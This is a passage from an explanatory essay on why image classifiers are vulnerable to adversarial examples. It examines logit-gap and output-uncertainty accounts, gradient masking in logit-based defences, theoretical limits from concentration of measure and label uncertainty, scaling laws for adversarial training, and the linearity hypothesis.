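The "perimeter" is the share of the data that lies within ε of the boundary on the correct side, divided by ε. Bungert and Stinson (2022) study its limit as ε shrinks to zero in *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning*. If the density of each class is continuous, the limit is the density of the data added up along the boundary. Their theorem uses a notion of limit suited to minimisation problems, which does not guarantee convergence for each classifier. But when the boundary is smooth and the densities are continuous, the amount of data in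 a thin strip on either side of the boundary is proportional to the strip's width, and this is sufficient for the power law.

The constant A thus measures how dense the data is at the boundary. Excessive linearity, a poor architecture, misleading training data or a bad training procedure could each put the boundary where the data is dense, and the exponent would be 1 in every case.

The shared exponent is still informative, because it could have been different. If the density of inputs near the boundary were proportional to their distance from it, the error would grow as ε². If the boundary ran through empty space, there would be no adversarial error until ε exceeded the distance from the boundary to the nearest input. Photographs of different things may well have empty space between them, and a network could put its boundary there. Exponents of 0.9 to 1.3 suggest that none of the networks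 in the study did so, and any theory of adversarial examples has to be consistent with this result.

Cubuk and colleagues also offer a reason why the density does not vanish, which the geometric argument does not. They point to the steady rate of near-ties among independent logits and call it an inherent uncertainty. However, the same mathematics applies to the heights of the two tallest pupils in each of many school classes. The share of classes in which those heights differ by less than one millimetre is about half the share in which they differ by less than two, and this does not depend on anyone being uncertain about who is taller.

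Small logit gaps may also be a result of where the decision boundary lies, rather than the cause of the vulnerability. The top two logits tie on the boundary by definition, and logits change continuously with the input, so inputs very close to the boundary have small gaps. If the boundary ran through crowded regions for some other reason, the gap statistics would be much the same. Near-ties can explain why adversarial error is not zero even at tiny budgets, but every network has them, so their existence alone can't explain why one ImageNet network loses 10 percentage points of accuracy at a budget of 0.2 and another loses 25.

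### Gaps matter only relative to sensitivity

The more fragile networks may have more near-ties. Testing this requires comparing gaps across networks, but the gaps have no natural scale. In the two-pixel example, a tenfold rescaling widened the gap and left the distances unchanged. Across a whole dataset, the same rescaling would make small gaps a tenth as common without making the network more robust.

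Sensitivity can also differ between networks with identical gaps. Suppose that in two networks the gap has a density of 0.05 per logit near zero, so 5% of images have a gap below 1, 10% below 2, and so on up to a gap of 4. An attack closes the gap by 2 logits per unit of ε in the first network and by 20 in the second.

| Budget ε | Gaps closed, sensitivity 2 | Error | Gaps closed, sensitivity 20 | Error |
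|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | below 0.1 | 0.5% | below 1 | 5% |
| 0.1 | below 0.2 | 1% | below 2 | 10% |
| 0.2 | below 0.4 | 2% | below 4 | 20% |

Both networks have an exponent of 1 and identical gaps, but one makes ten times as many errors as the other, so measuring only the gaps would not reveal this difference.

Croce and Hein designed one of the attacks in AutoAttack to avoid this problem. Its loss divides the gap between the correct class's logit and the highest other logit by the gap between the first and third highest logits, so rescaling the logits has no effect. The CIFAR-10 defence whose logits they rescaled had a clean accuracy of 81.30%. Because its logits were large, it kept 79.67% under their version of PGD with the usual loss, but it kept only 41.16% under a version of the new loss that targets nine other classes in turn.

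Cubuk and colleagues' formula does include sensitivity, as a network-specific rescaling of the perturbation budget. To first order, the gap divided by the sensitivity is the distance to the boundary. So if we defended the claim by redefining output uncertainty as a small gap relative to sensitivity, it would mean that networks are vulnerable because many inputs lie close to the boundary, which restates what needs explaining.

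*Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (Galloway, Taylor and Moussa, 2018) argues the opposite, that an overly confident model is more likely to be vulnerable. The same objection applies, since rescaling changes confidence too, and neither high nor low confidence is enough to make a network fragile.

### The law holds far below the usual budgets

The power-law fits stop at budgets of 0.2 on ImageNet and 1 on CIFAR-10, whereas defences for CIFAR-10 are usually tested at 8. If an ImageNet network that loses 10 to 25 points at 0.2 kept losing accuracy at the same rate, it would lose 400 to 1,000 points at 8, which is impossible, so the curve must flatten long before then. At 8, the ordinary ResNet-18 networks that Seguin and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 had no accuracy left, so the attack could make them misclassify practically every image they had classified correctly.

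The density of distances at zero is a poor guide to performance at such budgets. For example, one network's distances might be spread evenly from 0 to 10, while in another network a tenth of the images have distances spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the rest lie beyond 10. Both networks lose 2 percentage points of accuracy at a budget of 0.2. At a budget of 8, the first loses 80 points and the second loses 10. The networks differ in how far the typical image is from the boundary, which the small-budget law does not measure.

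Cubuk and colleagues acknowledge part of this by suggesting that a separate mechanism operates at large budgets, where the error levels off and hardly depends on ε. They cite a 2017 observation by Papernot and colleagues that defences effective only against small perturbations merely mask gradients, while those effective against larger ones also work when the attacker cannot see the network.

One-step adversarial training changed the error at larger budgets but left it nearly unchanged below 0.2, which gives some support to the idea of a second mechanism. The levelling-off of the curve is weaker evidence. Error under one-step attacks probably levels off because a long step overshoots the region where the gradient is reliable. Under stronger attacks, the error keeps rising until no accuracy is left, as it did for the ordinary ResNet-18. Whether or not a second mechanism exists, output uncertainty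 as Cubuk and colleagues derived it explains at most the errors at very small budgets.

### Penalising uncertain outputs

The natural way to test a cause is to change it. Cubuk and colleagues did this by adding a penalty on entropy, a measure of how evenly the network spreads its probabilities over the classes:

new loss = old loss + λ · entropy, where entropy = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when every class has an equal share, so the penalty pushes the network towards confident answers and wide logit gaps. Many training methods instead penalise confidence to improve clean accuracy.

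With λ = 4.5, the penalty raised accuracy under attack for two kinds of MNIST network, a convolutional one and one that ignores the layout of the pixels. It helped with or without adversarial training, and other values of λ gave similar results. A CIFAR-10 network trained with λ = 3 also did better under attack, and its clean accuracy stayed at 94%. For the MNIST network that ignores pixel layout, clean accuracy fell by 0.8 points. Cubuk and colleagues found that the gaps in this network had widened as intended. Fewer images had small gaps, though the density near zero kept the same form.

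These results match what the output-uncertainty explanation predicts, but they come from white-box attacks, in which the attacker has the network's weights and can compute its gradients. A black-box attacker lacks the weights and often builds adversarial examples on another network, hoping they will also fool the target. The penalty brought no significant improvement against black-box attacks, so Cubuk and colleagues searched for better architectures instead.

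If the penalty had moved the boundary well away from the images, examples built on other networks should also have failed more often. The results look more like gradient masking, where the penalty only makes the gradients less useful, so white-box attacks fail while transferred examples work as before. Athalye and colleagues list a related warning sign, black-box attacks that outperform white-box ones. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so this means the white-box attack is not working properly.

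An entropy penalty could easily mask gradients, because a network can lower its entropy just by enlarging its logits. In the example with logits of 4 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and 0 for "truck", the entropy is 0.64. Doubling the logits lowers it to 0.37 and leaves every boundary in place. Larger logits also bring on the vanishing gradients that Croce and Hein describe. They write the gradient of the usual loss as

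∇L = (p_y − 1) ∇z_y + Σ pᵢ ∇zᵢ

where y is the correct class and the sum runs over the other classes. All of these coefficients approach zero as p_y approaches 1, and once the gradient vanishes completely, FGSM does not move the pixels at all.

This can't fully explain the results, because most of the reported tests used the one-step least-likely-class attack. That attack uses the loss for a class whose probability is near zero, so the coefficient on that class's gradient is close to −1 and the gradient does not vanish. If masking explains these results too, the penalty must have curved the network's response so that a single long step missed adversarial examples that a more careful search would have found. Alternatively, the penalty may have made the network slightly more robust, and a black-box test might be too crude to detect the gain. A one-step attack is too weak to distinguish between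 these possibilities.

### Logit pairing and logit squeezing

Researchers later put other defences that act on the logits through much harder tests. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) proposed training networks to give similar logits to an image and its adversarially altered copy. They reported 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet under white-box PGD, up from 1.5% for the previous best defence. They also proposed two methods that need less computation and no attacks during training: clean logit pairing, which trains the network to give similar logits to pairs of unaltered images, and logit squeezing, which penalises large logits.

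In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) tested the ImageNet network that Kannan and colleagues had released. Raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 lowered its accuracy considerably. With up to 1,000 steps, at a budget of 16, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the attack produced its target class in 98.6% of cases. Plots of the loss around individual images showed a bumpier surface than in an ordinary network, which slowed the attack but did not stop it. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but said that their published figures came from different, unreleased models.

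Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, trained their own networks with all three methods. They attacked each network first with the default PGD settings, then with more and larger steps and up to 10,000 random starting points per image on MNIST and 100 on CIFAR-10. The perturbation budgets were 76.5 out of 255 for MNIST (0.3 on the 0–1 scale) and 16 out of 255 for CIFAR-10, twice the usual figure.

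| Training | MNIST, default PGD | MNIST, strongest PGD | CIFAR-10, default PGD | CIFAR-10, strongest PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 4.1% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 5.0% | 27.0% | 1.7% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 96.0% | 88.9% | 23.6% | 10.7% |
| Adversarial training, half of images attacked | 95.6% | 88.2% | 18.6% | 7.3% |

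The two methods that need little compute lost nearly all their apparent robustness. Adversarial logit pairing kept much more of it on MNIST and some on CIFAR-10, but it attacks images during training, so its success is not evidence that acting on the logits alone works. Mosbach and colleagues leave open whether adversarial logit pairing's small advantage over adversarial training is real or comes from a distorted loss surface.

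They also tried SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs. On MNIST, the network trained with logit squeezing kept 54.1% accuracy under SPSA but only 5.0% under the strongest PGD attack. High accuracy under an attack that does not use the network's own gradients therefore does not prove robustness either.

Mosbach and colleagues did not test the entropy penalty, so their results don't show directly that it fails. But logit squeezing discourages large logits and so tends to shrink the gaps between them, whereas the entropy penalty widens those gaps, and both seemed to make networks more robust under weak attacks. If gap width were the cause of robustness, at least one of the methods should have reduced it. The results are easy to reconcile if both methods mainly interfere with the attacker's search.

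### Smaller gaps and more robustness

Adversarial training provides the clearest case of gaps and robustness moving in opposite directions. Seguin and colleagues tested their ResNet-18 networks at a budget of 8 with the two PGD variants from AutoAttack:

| Dataset and training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 94.5% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 74.0% | 41.5% |
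| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 76.1% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial | 49.1% | 19.3% |

Adversarially trained networks had small gaps on CIFAR-100 as well as CIFAR-10. By Cubuk and colleagues' measure, the more robust networks were more uncertain. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) likewise describes adversarially trained models as under-confident by nature.

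A defender of the explanation can reply that adversarial training lowers sensitivity by more than it increases the near-ties, as the measurements by Szymkowiak and colleagues suggest. But then sensitivity, not output uncertainty, accounts for the difference between the two kinds of network. The defender can also object that a budget of 8 is outside the derivation's range, but then the derivation does not explain robustness at that budget.

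The size of the gaps on training images does not reliably indicate robustness either. Seguin and colleagues found that late in adversarial training these gaps had grown to resemble those of an ordinary network, yet the network was still robust. The gaps on test images stayed small.

Seguin and colleagues ran another experiment that comes close to holding the gaps fixed while changing everything else about the outputs. They trained new "student" networks on unaltered CIFAR-10 images to reproduce the logits of an adversarially trained "teacher". For some students, they first rearranged the teacher's logits among the classes. This didn't change the highest and second-highest values, so all the students had the same target gap for each training image.

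| Logits that the student learned to reproduce | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's own | 75.2% | 30.4% |
| Top class kept, the other values shuffled | 77.6% | 13.3% |
| The same, with the teacher's mistakes corrected | 92.1% | 0.1% |
| The teacher's values, in an ordinary network's order of classes | 87.9% | 0.00% |

Robustness ranged from 30.4% to zero, depending on which classes received which scores. Correcting the teacher's mistakes removed almost all the robustness that had survived the shuffling, so those mistakes evidently carried useful information about which classes resemble each other. The control is imperfect because the students may not have reproduced their target gaps exactly on new images. Still, if the size of the gaps determined robustness, students with the same target gaps should not have differed so much.

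## Do uncertain labels or high dimensions rule out a robust classifier?

If the size of the logit gaps does not determine robustness, the cause of the vulnerability may lie in the task rather than the network. Two arguments suggest that the task may not allow a robust classifier at all. The first is that in a space with thousands of dimensions, almost every input is close to the classifier's errors. The second is that some images have no clear label, so no classifier can be right about them and everything near them. Both arguments lead to numerical limits on robust accuracy, which we can compare with the scores of trained networks.

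### How a small error region can lie near most inputs

Suppose a classifier is wrong about 1% of inputs. An attacker succeeds whenever a change within the budget ε moves an input into this error region. In some distributions, nearly all inputs lie within ε of the region, whatever its shape. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure.

Take random images with 3,072 pixel values, each following its own bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.25. Under an ℓ2 budget, the error region with the fewest inputs nearby is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. A half-space that holds 1% of the inputs begins 2.33 standard deviations from the centre, and a budget of ε brings its edge closer by ε/0.25 standard deviations. So

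share of inputs in or within ε of the error region = Φ(−2.33 + ε/0.25)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t.

| ℓ2 budget ε | Share of inputs in or near the error region |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 37% |
| 1 | 95% |

Two such images are typically 19.6 apart, so a change of 1 is about a twentieth of the usual distance between inputs, yet it is enough to move 95% of them into the error region. The number of pixels does not appear in the formula, but it matters because the distance between inputs grows with its square root, while the change needed to reach the error region stays the same. With only one pixel, a change of 1 would not be small, because it would be more than three times the average distance between two inputs.

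Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, credit several groups with turning this into an argument that adversarial examples are unavoidable, among them Gilmer and colleagues (2018), Shafahi and colleagues (2019) and Mahloujifar and colleagues (2019). These groups proved that if the inputs are concentrated in the norm that the attacker uses, no classifier with a given rate of clean errors can be robust. In the form that Mahloujifar and colleagues gave it, for classifiers with a clean error of at least α,

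highest possible robust accuracy = 1 − smallest share of inputs in or within ε of a region that holds a share α

The result does not apply to a classifier that makes no errors, because it has no error region to reach.

The choice of norm matters as much as the dimension. On the same random images, an attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 can move each pixel by at most an eighth of a standard deviation. If a classifier erred only on the 1% of images with the brightest first pixel, this attack could raise its error rate to only 1.4%. For these images, concentration therefore allows a robust accuracy of at least 98.6% under the norm that most CIFAR-10 tests use.

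Photographs are also very different from random pixels. Suppose they form 100 tight clusters, each with 1% of the images and each farther than ε from all the others. A classifier that mislabels one whole cluster has a 1% error region, but a perturbation of at most ε cannot move an image from any other cluster into that region. This is true for any number of pixels. If real data occupy small, separated parts of the input space in this way, high dimension alone does not make adversarial examples unavoidable.

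Estimates for real images suggest that concentration has little effect at the usual perturbation budget. Zhang and Evans report that, for CIFAR-10 classifiers with a clean error of about 8%, it limits robust accuracy at ℓ∞ 8/255 to about 90%. If a classifier gets 8% of the images wrong, then as few as another 2% need to be within 8/255 of an error. The best adversarially trained network at the time had a robust accuracy of only 66%.

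Zhang and Evans object that these limits do not depend on the labels, so reassigning every label in the dataset would leave them unchanged. In their example, the two classes form two bell-shaped clusters. The error region with the fewest inputs nearby is a half-space in the outer tail of one cluster, as far as possible from the other class. Any sensible classifier would get those inputs right and make its mistakes between the clusters, so no learning method would produce the theoretical best case.

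### How far apart are the classes?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, tested whether the classes in real datasets are separate. For each training image, and then for each test image, they found the nearest training image with a different label. The table gives the smallest ℓ∞ distances they found, with pixel values from 0 to 1. SVHN consists of photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet uses a subset of the ImageNet classes.

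| Dataset | Usual budget | Smallest distance between training images | Smallest distance from a test to a training image | Training distance ÷ budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 6.8 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 3.0 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 36 |

Yang and colleagues describe the separation as three to seven times the usual budget, which fits the first three datasets but understates the fourth. They had to exclude three of SVHN's 73,257 training examples (two copies of one picture with conflicting labels, and one very noisy picture) and a handful of similar cases from Restricted ImageNet.

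They also proved that classes this far apart allow a classifier that is both accurate and robust. Let 2r be the smallest distance between any two classes, and assign every input to the class with the nearest member. Now take an image of a cat and change it by at most r:

- Its distance to the cat class is at most r, because the original image is a cat.
- Its distance to any other class is at least 2r − r = r, because the original was at least 2r away.

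The cat class is still the nearest, or at worst tied, so this classifier is 100% accurate under attack at any budget below r. For the CIFAR-10 training images, r is 0.106, or 27 on the 0–255 scale, compared with a usual budget of 8. For MNIST, r is 0.37, which is above even the budget of 0.3 that Mądry and colleagues used.

The proof again divides the gap between class scores by their sensitivity to changes in the input. Yang and colleagues score each class by its distance from the input, divided by r, and their classifier picks the class with the lowest score. For an unaltered image, the correct class's score is at least 2 lower than any other, and moving the input by r changes each score by at most 1.

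The theorem covers every image a class could contain, but the distances were measured on finite samples. Among a billion more photographs, an image of a dog might be very close to an image of a cat. Yang and colleagues reply that such pairs must be rare because none appeared in the test sets. High accuracy and robustness on those test sets should therefore still be possible, they argue.

Such a classifier can also exist and still be very hard to learn. The ℓ∞ distance between two CIFAR-10 images is the largest difference across their 3,072 pixel values, so even two photographs of cats are usually far apart. A new photograph of a cat could easily be closer to a ship in the training set than to any of the cats. A rule that labels each image by its nearest training image would then get it wrong, even though the classes are separate. Yang and colleagues built small demonstration networks that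 were both accurate and robust on some of the datasets, and they attribute the shortfall elsewhere to current training methods rather than to the task.

### Images that people disagree about

Classes can be far apart in pixel space and still contain images with doubtful labels. To measure this doubt, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues asked 2,571 online workers to sort the CIFAR-10 test images into the ten classes (*Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, 2019). The workers had no time limit, and they saw an obvious image every 20 images as an attention check. Their dataset, CIFAR-10H, contains 511,400 judgments, or about 51 for each of the 10,000 images.

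Zhang and Evans used these judgments to give every image a label-uncertainty score:

label uncertainty = 1 − share choosing the official label + largest share choosing any other label

If the official label is "cat" and 80% of people choose "cat", 16% "dog" and 4% "deer", the score is 1 − 0.80 + 0.16 = 0.36. The score is 0 if everyone chooses the official label, 1 if people split evenly between it and one other class, and 2 if everyone chooses the same other class. More than 80% of the CIFAR-10 test images score below 0.1, and about 2% score above 0.7.

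Classifiers tend to fail on images with uncertain labels. Zhang and Evans examined leading models from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust networks that uses AutoAttack. The images each model misclassified had an average label uncertainty between 0.17 and 0.23, while the average for the whole test set was below 0.1. Among networks they trained themselves, with or without adversarial training, the more accurate ones misclassified images with more uncertain labels.

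However, an average of 0.2 is still low. An image gets that score when 90% of people choose the official label and the other 10% agree on an alternative. The average would also be 0.2 if one image in nine split people evenly between two labels and the rest scored 0.1. Most of the misclassified images could therefore be clear to people.

Zhang and Evans then recalculated the limit from concentration, considering only error regions with an average label uncertainty of at least 0.17. They approximated such regions by placing hypercubes one at a time around groups of images and keeping the placement with the fewest other images nearby. For classifiers with a clean error of about 8%, this lowered the limit on robust accuracy at 8/255 from about 90% to about 82%. The gap between a perfect classifier and the best network of the time then divides up as follows:

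| Source of the loss | Robust accuracy that remains | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Clean errors | 92% | 8 |
| Concentration | about 90% | 2 |
| Errors falling on doubtful images | about 82% | 8 |
| Unexplained | 66% | 16 |

The unexplained part is nearly half of the total. A network with fewer clean errors, or with its errors on different images, could exceed the 82% limit, because Zhang and Evans chose the threshold of 0.17 to match the errors of existing networks. Their search for error regions is also approximate, so the true limit is higher if the search missed a region with fewer images nearby.

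In a simpler and more direct test from the same study, Zhang and Evans let an adversarially trained network abstain on the 2% of test images with label uncertainty above 0.7. Its clean accuracy rose from 89.7% to 90.3%, and its robust accuracy from 59.5% to 60.4%. By these figures, the network had failed under attack on about 170 of the 200 most doubtful images, confirming that they are hard. But it had failed on about 4,050 images in total, so the most doubtful ones accounted for only 4% of the failures.

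Peterson and colleagues tried to make networks more robust by training them on people's uncertainty about the labels. They took eight types of network already trained on CIFAR-10 and trained them further on images from CIFAR-10H. One version of each network was trained on the official labels, and the other on the full distribution of human answers, such as 80% "cat" and 16% "dog". They then attacked both versions with FGSM, changing each pixel value by at most 4 on the 0–255 scale.

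Accuracy under attack was higher with the human labels for five of the eight types of network, lower for two and unchanged for one. The average rose from 20.8% to 24.5%. The largest gain was from 17% to 29%, for a variant of ResNet. The loss under attack also fell by roughly half, but this is weak evidence of robustness, because less confident predictions produce a lower loss when they are wrong.

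PGD removed almost all of the benefit, cutting accuracy to 0% for the networks trained on official labels and 1% for those trained on human labels. Peterson and colleagues point out that the loss rose more slowly in the second group, so the attacker had to work harder. But a defence that helps only against a single-step attack has not moved the decision boundary far from the images. If missing information about label ambiguity were a major cause of vulnerability, training on human labels should have helped more.

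### A theoretical limit that trained networks exceed

*Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (Zhang and Sun, 2024) derives a stricter limit from uncertain labels. Certified robust accuracy is the share of test images for which a proof rules out every adversarial example within the perturbation budget. Zhang and Sun calculate that it cannot exceed 67.49% on CIFAR-10, and report that the best methods had reached 62.84% by 2023.

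Their starting point is the Bayes error, the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve:

Bayes error = average over inputs of (1 − probability of the most likely class)

If a certain blurred image shows a cat 70% of the time and a dog 30% of the time, the best possible guess is "cat", and it is wrong in 30% of cases. To turn this into a limit on robustness, Zhang and Sun proceed in three steps:

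1. They estimate how densely the images of each class fill each part of the input space.
2. They spread every image's label evenly over all the inputs within the budget, because a robust classifier has to give them all the same answer. This blurs the classes into one another, and they prove that it can never lower the Bayes error. In one two-dimensional test case it raised the error from 5.39% to 9.66%.
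3. They count as lost every blurred input within the budget of a boundary between classes. Elsewhere, they count only the inputs whose label differs from the most likely one.

For CIFAR-10 the calculated loss is 32.51%, although the Bayes error of the unblurred data was no more than 5.2%.

The limit of 67.49% applies to an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, a quarter of the usual 8/255. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a network that scores 73.71% under AutoAttack at 8/255. Any image that withstands all changes up to 8/255 also withstands those up to 2/255, so the network's robust accuracy at 2/255 must be at least as high.

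Zhang and Sun derive their limit for every possible classifier, whether or not anyone can certify it, so attack results can also test the limit. An attack is weaker evidence than a proof because it may miss adversarial examples. But for the limit to hold, AutoAttack would have had to miss adversarial examples within 2/255 on at least 6% of the test images while searching a range four times as wide. That is very unlikely, so one of the assumptions behind the limit is probably wrong.

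The density estimate in step 1 is the most likely source of the error. Zhang and Sun used kernel density estimation, which puts a smooth bump of probability around each image and adds the bumps together. In 3,072 dimensions, a few thousand images per class leave almost all of the space empty, and bumps wide enough to fill it will overlap with those of other classes. But Yang and colleagues found that the training images themselves are at least 0.212 apart if they come from different classes, 27 times the budget of 2/255. Steps 2 and 3 would give a limit of 100% if they were applied to those images instead of the estimated densities.

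Zhang and Sun anticipate the objection that real datasets are well separated. They reply that cameras and compression lose information, and that people disagree about more than a third of the CIFAR-10 images in CIFAR-10H. These are good reasons to expect some Bayes error, but they support at most the original 5.2%. The other 27 percentage points come from the blurring.

Step 3 is also flawed, because Zhang and Sun's formula can understate the achievable robustness even when the densities are known exactly. Suppose all inputs of one class sit at 0 on a line, all inputs of the other class sit at 2.5, and the attacker can move each input by up to 1. A classifier that cuts the line at 1.25 classifies every input correctly after any such move, but the formula gives a limit of 75%. This is because the formula first spreads each input over a distance of 1 on either side, then requires the spread-out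 inputs to withstand another move of 1.

In a follow-up, Zhang and Sun (2024), in *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy*, ask what happens if the classifier may fail on a small share κ of the changes within the budget. With κ at 10% and the budget still at 2/255, the limit for CIFAR-10 rises by more than 27%, and one existing training method reaches 90.63%. But this is a much weaker requirement. They show that a classifier that is optimal under it is guaranteed to withstand every change only up to

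ε · (1 − (2κ)^(1/n))

where n is the number of pixel values. For a CIFAR-10 image and κ = 0.1, that is about ε/1,900. In high dimensions, adversarial examples can occupy a tiny part of the allowed range and still be easy for an attacker to find, so tolerating 10% failures tolerates nearly all of them.

### Attacks that change what people see

Bartoldson and colleagues approached the limit from the other direction, by measuring how robustness improves as adversarial training uses more resources. They trained Wide ResNets with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on up to 100 million artificial CIFAR-10 images from generative models. They then fitted a scaling law to the results:

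loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, leaving a loss of E. Bartoldson and colleagues let B and E depend on the quality of the artificial images to predict the effect of perfect ones.

The fitted law predicts that accuracy under attack at 8/255 would level off near 90% with perfect images and unlimited computing power. Reaching human level, also estimated at about 90%, would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. Scaling up the same training is therefore impractical.

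The fit also showed that earlier researchers had made their networks too large for the amount of data they used. With a better balance, a network with 79 million parameters scored 71.59% under AutoAttack. The previous best network for the same training compute had 267 million parameters and scored about one point less. A larger network than the 79-million-parameter one, trained on 500 million samples, reached the 73.71%, with a clean accuracy of 93.68%.

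In June 2026, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed this larger network first on RobustBench for CIFAR-10. The record may be somewhat higher, because *MeanSparse* (2024) reports improving on the best CIFAR-10 result by blocking small variations in the internal features of already trained networks. *VanillaBench* (2026) counted 98 robust CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench at 8/255, none published after 2024.

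The plateau near 90% is an extrapolation from networks that score much lower, and the formula assumes that some loss always remains. All the networks were Wide ResNets trained with the same adversarial training method, so E might be smaller for another architecture or method. A second experiment supports the prediction. In it, Bartoldson and colleagues checked whether people could still recognise the attacked images.

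Three members of Bartoldson and colleagues' team classified the 2,629 test images that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack. They classified about 64% correctly on average, while OpenAI's GPT-4 classified about 44% of the same images correctly. All three people did much better on the unaltered versions, so the attack had made the images harder to recognise. Assuming that people would recognise all of the other 7,371 images, the team put average human accuracy on the whole attacked test set at 90.46%, close to the plateau that the scaling law predicts.

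An image counted as valid if one person recognised it with high confidence or if at least two of the four participants, one of which was GPT-4, gave the right label. Of the 2,629 images, 727 were invalid. Some of these no longer showed anything clear. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, because the attack had produced a recognisable object of the wrong class.

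CIFAR-10H does not capture this kind of label uncertainty, because the original photograph may be clear and become ambiguous only after the attack. A test that still uses the original label then penalises a network for classifying the altered image as people would.

The study was small, and all three participants belonged to the research team. The attack targeted the network, so 90.46% doesn't estimate how well people would do on images designed to fool people. It also isn't a limit for every classifier. The nearest-class rule from Yang and colleagues' proof would keep the original label even for an image that now looks like a different animal, and that answer would count as correct on the benchmark. A score of 100% is therefore mathematically possible on these images, but a classifier that labels them as people do should score about 90%.

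This limit does not explain most of the failures. The other 1,902 images, or 72% of those that fooled the network, still showed the right object. Removing the invalid images raises the network's accuracy under attack only to 79.49%, while the estimate for people rises to 96.46%.

Ambiguity explains even less about ordinary networks. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which images designed to fool non-robust networks fooled people only when shown very briefly. At the same budget of 8/255, the ordinary CIFAR-10 networks that Seguin and colleagues trained had 0% accuracy. The difference between 0% and 73.71% on the same task must come from the networks, their training data or how they were trained.

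## How much does the architecture matter?

A network's architecture determines its input size, how its layers connect and how many trainable weights it has. If one of these choices made networks fragile, changing it would change their robustness even with the same data and training procedure. The oldest explanation of this kind is based on a property that nearly all architectures share.

### Many small changes that add up

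Goodfellow and colleagues begin with a single linear unit, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who moves every input by ε, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, raises the output by

change in output = ε · m · n

where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of a weight. No pixel changes by more than ε, but the effect on the output grows with the number of pixels.

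Suppose ε is 0.004, about one step of an 8-bit image on the 0–1 scale, and every weight has a size of 0.01. With 1,000 inputs, the attack moves the output by 0.04, while random changes of the same size would typically move it by 0.001. With 100,000 inputs, the attack moves the output by 4, and random changes would typically move it by 0.013.

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that deep networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear to be vulnerable to adversarial examples. The ReLU, a very common hidden unit, passes on positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Its designers wanted near-linear behaviour because it makes networks easier to train. If so, an attack that treats the whole network as linear should succeed, and FGSM, which does this, often succeeds. FGSM is exact for a two-class classifier with no hidden layers. One such classifier, trained to separate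 handwritten 3s from 7s, misclassified 1.6% of clean digits and 99% of those attacked with a budget of 0.25. Strongly non-linear networks whose units respond only to inputs close to a stored pattern were less vulnerable.

However, the formula leaves out how far the attacker has to move the score. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) points to experiments in which linear classifiers were not always vulnerable, and a simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose every pixel is 0.4 in dark images and 0.6 in bright ones, and a linear classifier gives each pixel the same weight m, with its boundary halfway between the classes. The attack changes the score by εmn, but a clean image's score is 0.1mn from the boundary. The attacker therefore needs an ε of 0.1 to reach the boundary, whether the image has 1,000 pixels or 100,000.

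*A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018) argues that adversarial examples exist when the decision boundary lies close to the data, regardless of the number of dimensions. Linearity lets small changes to the input add up, but they fool the classifier only if the differences between the classes do not add up in the same way.

The linear account also applies only to small changes. Szymkowiak and colleagues found that the response of ImageNet networks stopped being close to linear at changes of around 0.1 on the 0–255 scale. Linearity can help explain the smallest successful attacks on such networks, but it describes poorly how they respond at a budget of 8.

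### Do larger images make networks weaker?

By Goodfellow and colleagues' formula, a hundred times as many inputs make the attack a hundred times as strong if the weights stay the same size. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) point out in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that the weights get smaller as the number of inputs grows. Training normally starts from random weights whose variance is inversely proportional to the number of inputs, which keeps the signal equally strong from layer to layer. With n inputs, a typical weight is then about 1/√n in size, and the change in output becomes ε · n/√n = ε√n.

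| Inputs | Attack, weights of 0.01 | Attack, weights of 1/√n | Random change, weights of 1/√n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.004 |
| 100,000 | 4 | 1.3 | 0.004 |

The corrected effect grows tenfold rather than a hundredfold. This growth still matters because, with inputs of around 1, the unit's ordinary output is around 1 at both sizes. At 100,000 inputs, changing each input by one pixel step is enough to reverse that output.

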